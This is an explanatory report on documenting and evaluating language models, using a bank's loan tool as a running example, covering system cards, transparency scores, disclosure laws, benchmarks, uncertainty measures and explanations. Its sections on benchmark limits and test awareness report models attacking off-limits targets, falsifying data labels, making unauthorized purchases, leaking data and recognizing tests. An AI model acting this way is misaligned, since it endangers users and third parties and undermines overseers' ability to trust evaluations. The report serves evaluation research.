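Gebru and colleagues foresaw some of these difficulties. They wrote that creators who assemble a dataset from websites may have no way to ask people for consent or learn their age and sex, and that constantly changing data needs different datasheet questions. They also wanted creators to fill in datasheets by hand so that they would think about their choices. This works for a few thousand photographs, but software has to produce most of the description of a web-sized dataset.

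Even a very large dataset can be summarized usefully. A random sample of 10,000 documents is enough to estimate the share written in Spanish to within about one percentage point. Large datasets can also be public. FineWeb, a collection of web text that Hohensinner and colleagues describe, contains up to 15 trillion tokens. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends a datasheet for every training dataset. Datasheets and model cards remain popular among researchers, and *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has adopted model cards.

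### What a 2026 system card adds

Leading developers now publish system cards, which cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. The GPT-6 Astra card is about 40,000 words long and takes more than two hours to read. Most of what OpenAI added to the old format concerns danger and misuse. The card includes tests of whether users can trick Astra into giving harmful help, whether instructions hidden in a web page can take control of it, and whether it gets around restrictions. It also describes safeguards inside the company and findings from outside testers.

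The section on training data is much shorter than a datasheet. Only one sentence describes what Astra learned from, and it mentions "diverse datasets" filtered partly to reduce personal information. The section doesn't give the sources, the languages or the amount of text, so a bank can't use it to find out whether Astra learned from many British credit reports.

The card has a change log, which the original format lacked. Nineteen days after publication, on September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. Readers who had copied the first figures would have to check the card again to learn of the correction.

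A document of this length suits specialists, such as auditors, safety researchers and the software firm that builds the bank's tool. For everyone else, OpenAI published the card's opening seven-point overview as a separate page. The overview states that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and that its awareness of tests limits the evidence, but gives no figures for that awareness. A loan officer could read the overview in a few minutes but would not learn from it how often Astra misreads payslips.

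Documentation can be too technical as well as too long. Liao and Wortman Vaughan report that designers and analysts without training in machine learning can struggle with even the standard kind. They suggest interactive documents that let people try their own inputs, since no author can anticipate every use. The bank might learn more from ten minutes of testing with old payslips than from the whole card.

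### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of companies. It scores them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for six others. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

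The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Google scored 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses, and business customers may demand more information because they take on some of the risk.

Training data was the weakest area. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points on its basic properties, such as its size and mix of languages. IBM earned every point for data and computing, so full disclosure is possible, at least for a company with IBM's business. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage other companies from describing their data. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee transparency, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released theirs and scored below the average.

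The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. These figures are not precisely comparable, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the last two editions, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the old ones stricter. The list of companies also changed, and half as many submitted reports in 2025 as in 2024. But some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

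The index gives companies points for disclosing information, whether or not it is useful to a particular reader. A company earns as much for publishing an organizational chart as for revealing how much of a test was in the training data. The scores describe models released by May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, so they are a better guide to companies' habits than to the documents for current models.

### What the law now requires

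The index depends on what companies choose to publish, but governments have started to require some disclosure.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and penalties became possible a year later. With some exceptions for open models, developers must supply technical documentation to the companies that build on their models, and to the EU's AI Office if it asks. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training. A code of practice, written by 13 independent experts, describes one way to comply. By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed all of it and xAI had signed part. The five others, including Meta and DeepSeek, must show in some other way that they comply.

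Much of this information never reaches the public. Wan and colleagues write that the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the code, even reports on how well people can monitor a model's reasoning go to the AI Office.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also requires a short report with each new model, listing the model's release date, languages and intended uses, much like the first two sections of a model card. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). They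 will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These laws will help regulators more than they help the bank. The two state laws focus on severe risks such as large-scale attacks, and neither requires a developer to report how accurately its model reads loan applications. The European rules are more useful here because they give the software firm that adapts the model a right to documentation.

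Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor private disclosure. This approach has some merit, since a regulator can demand trade secrets that no company would publish. But an applicant who suspects that the bank's tool is unfair can't read a private filing.

### Why a benchmark score is less informative than a classifier's accuracy

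If the bank's classifier was right about 92% of old loans, it will probably be right about 92% of new ones, provided the applicants and the economy haven't changed much. The test uses the same form, output and decision as the real job. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions for comparing models, rarely matches a model's real use this closely.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a right answer. The classifier's prediction either matches the outcome or doesn't, but a language model can phrase the same recommendation in many ways. Older measures count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference answer is "The applicant should be declined", these measures score "The applicant should not be declined" higher than "I'd turn this one down", which has the right meaning but shares no words with the reference.

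Developers therefore often use another language model as the grader, so the score also depends on that model's judgment and on the rules it applies. HealthBench, a test of health advice, is a good example. A language model checks each answer against criteria that doctors wrote, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy them. OpenAI corrects for this with a formula:

adjusted score = score − 2.99 × (average length − 2,000) / 500

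Length here is the number of characters in an answer. The correction changes the ranking:

| Model | Score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |

Astra is third before the correction and first after it. The correction is reasonable, because padding an answer doesn't help a patient. But the scores are close enough that the choice of penalty determines the winner, and OpenAI itself thinks HealthBench is too noisy to measure much further progress. It recommends a newer version for clinicians, on which Astra comes first with or without the correction.

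Scores also depend on the prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changes in formatting alone could move the accuracy of Llama-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That model was much weaker than today's, and punctuation shouldn't affect a good model. But even a good model should respond to changes in a prompt's meaning, and these can also change the result a great deal. When AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. After the testers stated more explicitly that internet access was off limits, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra was right to respond to the clearer instruction, but as a result no single figure describes how often it attacks things it shouldn't.

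Contamination happens when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data. Suppose a model would score 60% on a 1,000-question test without contamination, but 200 of the questions were in its training data and it memorized the answers. It gets those 200 right and 480 of the other 800, so it scores 68%. An outsider can't correct for this without knowing how much the test and the training data overlap. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index adequately disclosed this overlap, although 12 published results from tests of their models' abilities. Only two released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat their tests.

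Tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score doesn't show whether a model is slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

The last difficulty is construct validity, or whether a test measures what its name suggests. A benchmark for "financial reasoning" might consist of exam questions that a model can answer from memory. A high score would then be weak evidence that the model can recognize that a payslip shows a monthly salary.

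Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half didn't clearly define the concept they were supposed to measure. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without those, readers can easily mistake luck for skill. For example, if two models score 82% and 78% on a 200-question test, the gap could easily be due to chance.

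Benchmarks are still useful for showing large differences between models on the same questions, and a model that fails simple arithmetic questions shouldn't be used to calculate debts. But it is a mistake to treat a model's benchmark score as its accuracy at some other job.

### The same model with different instructions

A score can belong to the base model, to an adapted model or to the finished application, and the three may differ a lot. OpenAI's tests of workplace tasks show how much a set of instructions can change. The tasks involved email, web browsing and sales software, and the testers wrote them to tempt the model into mistakes such as unauthorized purchases. OpenAI ran them with and without its confirmation policy, the instructions that tell a deployed agent when to stop and ask the user for approval. These are some of the rates of bad outcomes:

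| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

OpenAI labels the runs without the policy "base model", but Astra and Sol had already gone through post-training. The runs with and without the policy differ only in the instructions. Moving from Sol to Astra reduces bad outcomes by 15.4 percentage points without the policy and by 5 points with it, and users get the policy by default. A customer who looked only at the first figure would expect about three times the benefit measured under the default.

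Neither comparison describes the bank's tool, which has its own instructions, retrieved documents and filters. Many of the card's other safety tests leave out the safeguards used in OpenAI's own products, because the company wants to know how the model behaves without them. That is sensible for a developer, but the results are a poor estimate of what users will experience.

Some questions can only be answered by testing the finished application. Liao and Wortman Vaughan give the example of a search engine built on a language model. Researchers have to watch people use it to find out whether it helps them. The bank could run its finished tool on several thousand old loan applications, compare the recommendations with what happened to the loans, and break the results down by age. That would give the bank much of the information that the classifier's accuracy figure provided. It would also reduce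 the risk of contamination, since the files were never public.

### When a model recognizes the test

All of these methods rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. That assumption is now doubtful for tests of behavior such as deception. In the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehavior rose when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, which suggests that recognizing a test can affect the result.

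The Astra card has more recent evidence from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it was in a test. At one high setting for reasoning effort, this happened in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehavior aren't substantial evidence either way.

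Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's cybersecurity simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the test exaggerates the danger. AISI hasn't settled whether this is the case. It notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models took actions outside their limits after deciding that parts of a real environment were simulated. A model willing to attack fake targets is therefore still a risk if it sometimes mistakes real targets for fake ones.

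One solution is to make tests more like real use. In its simulation of coding tasks, OpenAI had each model continue real past tasks from the same point. Signs of test awareness were much rarer than in Apollo's tests, at 9.6% of cases for Astra and 2.8% for Sol, though still above the 0.76% in the original conversations. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, and the gap grew slightly, to 57%, when OpenAI left out every case in which either model showed such signs.

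That is reassuring, but the check can only rule out awareness that a model writes down. Astra's reasoning is less revealing than Sol's, so Astra may recognize tests without mentioning it. OpenAI also asked Sol to pick the real conversation from pairs of real and simulated ones. Sol mistakenly chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean Sol couldn't tell them apart. This is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic to Sol, but Astra is more capable and may notice things that Sol misses.

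The bank has an advantage over the AI companies here because it can run old applications through its tool in the usual format, without adding anything meant to elicit bad behavior. A real file from last year also contains few clues that its outcome is already known.

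## How can a language model's uncertainty be measured and shown?

Confidence estimates can help a user, such as a loan officer, judge whether to trust a particular answer, whereas a test score measures performance across thousands of questions. The better estimates identify wrong answers well above chance on short factual questions, but they do much worse on agents' long tasks. Showing people these estimates changes how much they trust an answer, but the main experiments so far haven't found that it makes their decisions more accurate.

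### Calibration and expected calibration error

As with the bank's classifier, calibrated confidence matches accuracy at every level, so about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 should be right. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

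ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose the bank asks its tool 1,000 questions about lending policy and gets these invented results:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

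The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.13. The tool is overconfident in every bin, but the ECE alone doesn't show this because it ignores the direction of the gap. The ECE also depends on the number of bins and where their borders fall. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that these choices can change which method looks best.

A tool can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The tool got 680 answers right, so if it had reported 0.68 every time, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help the officer decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.65 for the table and would be 0.5 if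 the tool always reported 0.68.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUROC values on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Values in this range are less useful than they sound, since in the paper's example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% requires withholding more than half of its correct answers.

### Why token probabilities are hard to read

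The bank's old classifier chose between two outcomes, so its probability had a clear meaning. A language model's probability is similarly clear on a multiple-choice question, because the whole answer is one letter.

When the answer to an open question can be worded in several ways, the probability of one wording can understate the model's confidence in the answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If each has a probability of 0.3, the model gives the fact a probability of 0.9, even though no single wording looks likely. A high token probability can also mislead. Once a model has written "The capital of France is Ly", the next token will almost certainly be "on", but the answer is wrong.

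### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separate doubt about facts from choice of wording. Their software samples about ten answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialized model can judge. The software then calculates the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

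H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, eight meaning Paris and two meaning Lyon. If every wording counts as its own group, each share is 0.1 and the entropy is ln 10 = 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If the answers are grouped by meaning, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats. Counting each wording separately makes the model appear to be guessing, even though most of its answers agree.

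The researchers tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for spotting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. A third method, which asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the score, had an AUROC of 0.70.

Semantic entropy can catch answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, but its main limit is that it misses mistakes the model learned in training and makes every time. Ten answers that all mean Lyon have an entropy of zero, just like ten that all mean Paris. If many web pages repeat the same myth about credit files, the bank's tool could repeat it too and appear completely certain.

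Grouping answers also requires judgment. Farquhar and colleagues asked a language model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Their software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

### Four sources of confidence

Confidence can come from token probabilities, repeated sampling, a probe on the activations, or the model's own statement, such as "I'm 90% sure". The figures in this table come from different models and questions, so they are only a rough guide:

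| Source | Access needed | Extra cost | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Almost none | AUROC of 0.75 on multiple-choice questions; post-training often harms calibration |
| Repeated sampling | Text only | About ten more answers, plus grouping | AUROC of 0.79; base models are well calibrated on short answers, but many post-trained ones are overconfident |
| Probe on activations | White-box | Labeled examples, then almost none | AUROC of 0.69, and lower on unfamiliar kinds of question |
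| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | ECE of 0.60 to 0.90 on hard factual questions |

The multiple-choice figure comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues' *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. The probe figure is from Farquhar and colleagues. A different kind of probe learns to predict semantic entropy from a single run, which *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes as a way to avoid the extra computation of repeated sampling.

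The figures for stated confidence come from *BAS* (2026), which used SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be hard. An ECE of 0.80 could mean a model reports 95% confidence in answers that are right 15% of the time. Recalibration, which adjusts the reported numbers to match accuracy on questions with known answers, cut the ECE to a few percentage points.

But recalibration can't show which answers are wrong. When Lin and colleagues tested agents, it reduced the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B to zero by giving nearly every run the same forecast. The forecasts then distinguished successful runs from failed ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

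### Why post-training and reasoning harm calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated. Many post-trained models weren't, usually because they were overconfident.

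The paper argues that pre-training tends to correct a model's overconfidence because doing so is an easy way to reduce its loss. For example, if a base model gives its top answers a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every wording of those answers would reduce its loss. Reinforcement learning rewards something else, so it doesn't tend to make this correction. The researchers have proved only part of this argument, but a comparison of three related Mistral models fits it. Fine-tuning on example answers left calibration fairly good, while further training on pairs of answers, with one marked as better, made it much worse.

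Rewards can also encourage overconfidence directly. The models that score answers during reinforcement learning often favor confident answers, whether or not they are right, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point, a model with a 20% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt.

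When base models reasoned in writing before answering grade-school math questions, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the sampled answers. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted poor calibration here because their explanation of calibration applies only if a model can tell what it is likely to answer before it starts writing, and reasoning is most useful when the model can't tell.

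A model's confidence can also become more or less informative as it reasons. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, confidence becomes informative only once the model has committed to an approach. After on-policy distillation, in which a model generates text and learns from another model's guidance on it, confidence is informative early but can later be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

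### What people do with uncertainty

The obvious way to show uncertainty is to highlight the tokens to which the model assigned a low probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 30 programmers, who corrected faulty code from OpenAI's Codex model in three short tasks. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find those tokens, the researchers asked nine other people to fix the code, with six assigned to each task, and marked whatever at least four of the six changed.

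| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting likely edits saved about a minute compared with highlighting improbable tokens. It saved less time compared with no highlights, and that difference was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

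One task shows why highlighting improbable tokens was so unhelpful. The code's main error was an unwanted "0", and the edit highlights marked only that. The highlights for improbable tokens marked correct words such as "class" and "return", where the code could have continued in another way.

However, the edit highlights came from people who had fixed the same code, so they were close to an answer key. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. The study is therefore better evidence about what programmers want to see than about whether software can provide it.

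Words can also convey uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues had people read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. These estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for confidence calculated from the model's token probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at recognizing errors.

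The researchers then varied the wording between "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", and people were more confident when the wording was more confident. To simulate a tool that hedges accurately, the researchers kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

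But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, probably because most participants didn't know enough to find a better answer. Those who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A loan officer who is warned that the tool is unsure about an applicant's income can check the payslip.

Small differences in wording may matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

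One experiment tested how much detail to show by giving 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from gpt-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, and others saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. Showing uncertainty for each word raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Showing it for each step led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt they could judge the answer from the display. No version improved participants' accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%.

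These results don't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in graphic design, and the word display used token probabilities while the other two used stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with good uncertainty estimates because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of ordinary models. More accurate estimates might have helped people more.

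### Long reports

Each claim in a report can be right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues took biographies generated by GPT-4, split them into 150 factual claims, and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the semantic entropy for each claim. This found errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But with two questions per claim, a report of 100 claims would need 600 extra answers.

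*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies semantic entropy without the extra questions. Its software samples 25 complete texts and checks whether each one supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The drawback is that the entropy can be high just because some texts omit the claim. If 12 texts support a claim and 13 don't mention it, the entropy is 0.69 nats, even though no text contradicts it.

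It is also unclear how to combine the results. If each of 100 claims has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole report has only a 37% chance of being right. But errors are often correlated. For example, a misread salary will also make the debt-to-income ratio wrong.

### Agents

The same problem is worse for agents, because each step depends on earlier ones. An agent can be perfectly calibrated at every step and still give a badly wrong estimate for the whole task. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and correctly reports 50% confidence in each. Multiplying these gives 25% for the whole task. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps always succeed or fail together, and it never succeeds if one step succeeds only when the other fails.

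Asking for one estimate of the whole task avoids the multiplication but hasn't worked well either. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks and had a second agent, built on the same model, review each finished solution:

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
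| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction reduced confidence in good and bad solutions about equally, so the reviewer became less confident overall without getting better at finding failures. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more for bad solutions than for good ones, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

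Calibration also changes during a task. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps and asked for its chance of success at each step. Its estimates averaged 12 percentage points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. A single average across all steps would partly hide this change. Successful runs tend to finish early, so a run that is still going at step 45 is probably failing, but the model's estimates didn't reflect that. A baseline that used only the number of steps taken had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for the model's estimates. The researchers also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on short research questions, and it was overconfident at every step.

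Studies disagree about whether overconfidence grows as an agent works. It grew for the Claude Sonnet models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), but Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell. Three-quarters of the way through a run, Claude Opus 4.5 had become too pessimistic. Its confidence fell more in runs that succeeded (46 percentage points on average) than in runs that failed (38), so a drop in confidence was not a reason to stop a run.

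An agent can't work out what to do next from an uncertainty score alone, even a well-calibrated one. It should ask the applicant if a payslip doesn't make clear whether a salary is monthly or yearly, but if it doesn't know the bank's current policy, it should look it up. Lin and colleagues therefore want estimates of how much stepping in at a given moment would improve the outcome, but researchers don't yet have standard methods or benchmarks for such estimates.

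## Which explanations help which people, and in which settings?

People usually like explanations, and they often follow a model's advice more when it comes with one. They also do this when the advice is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. Explanations seem to improve decisions mainly when they make a wrong answer easier to catch, for example by showing the evidence next to the answer. People in different jobs can check different things, so an explanation that helps a programmer may be useless to a doctor.

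*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) explains that trust is an attitude, while reliance is behavior that researchers can observe. Overreliance is therefore different from too much trust. Researchers usually measure overreliance by how often people accept wrong answers.

### Two older warnings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) found that people can get worse at catching a model's mistakes when they see its internals. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some saw the weights behind them. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model when it overpriced two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.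 In a later experiment, this difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartments were unusual, so the weights had probably distracted people.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people and a model do better together than apart. About 100 people in each condition judged whether reviews were positive or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. On beer reviews, the model alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Highlighting the words behind the answer made no significant difference (88%). On both beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

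### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with a language model's answers. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, along with answers from "Theta", a fictional language model. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know this. An answer could come with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), three clickable sources, both or neither. This is how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

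| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

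Whether people do best with explanations, sources or both depends on how often the model is right. When Theta was right half the time, participants' accuracy was 44.5% with neither, 47.7% with explanations, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. If participants were just as accurate when the model was right, and just as accurate when it was wrong, a model that was right 90% of the time would raise these figures to 62.7%, 72.1%, 69.2% and 74.2%. Explanations would then help more than sources, even though people would still catch fewer of the model's mistakes with explanations. These estimates are rough because people might treat a more reliable model differently.

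Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with such answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when a wrong answer had a consistent explanation. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

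Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. The researchers had checked that the sources were real and relevant, which users can't assume.

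### Why explanations sometimes help

Language models can also make an explanation more or less persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each, either about whether a student would pass a class or about whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

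People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but their accuracy didn't detectably change. The effect on reliance was small, and the type of explanation accounted for about 3% of the differences between people. In an unplanned analysis, explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, which may explain why accuracy stayed the same. Extremely persuasive explanations mostly slowed people down.

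*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the strongest result in favor of explanations. On LSAT questions, people who saw a language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its predictions. People who saw explanations also did better than the model alone, which was right 60% of the time.

However, they corrected fewer than half of the model's mistakes. For their total to reach 72.5%, they must have followed its right answers more than 87% of the time, up from 62.5% without explanations. At least 15 of the 24 points of improvement therefore came from accepting right answers more often rather than from rejecting wrong ones.

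One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, while nothing in a student's profile proves that the student passed. In support of this, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, cite earlier work showing that explanations help only when people can use them to verify an answer, and that people verify only when it takes little effort. But the task can't be the whole reason, because expert explanations raised accuracy on the LSAT questions only to 55.5%, and they made no significant difference on the LSAT questions in the 2020 study.

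### A programmer revising a prompt

Suppose a programmer at the software firm learns that the bank's tool sometimes mistakes monthly pay for yearly pay. The programmer has to decide how to change the prompt, then check whether the change worked. The best-supported method is to edit the prompt and rerun it on several hundred old payslips with known answers, because this directly measures how often the tool still makes the mistake.

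Feature attribution might help programmers decide which sentence of a prompt to edit first. This use is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect, because it comes from tests of whether attribution scores match the model's behavior rather than whether programmers who see the scores write better prompts.

Programmers can also read the model's reasoning, and its format may matter. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with a deliberate error inserted in some of the examples. These are the results for three of them:

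| Format | Preferred by | Found the error | Saw an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan first, then steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The most popular format was one of the worst for finding errors. The false-alarm rates are weaker evidence, because each person judged each format for errors only once, so 7.7% and 19.2% probably represent two and five people out of 26. The examples also averaged fewer than four steps. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people diagnosed errors in much longer reasoning. Many found the reasoning repetitive and overwhelming, and one wanted a tool that would check each step and flag likely errors.

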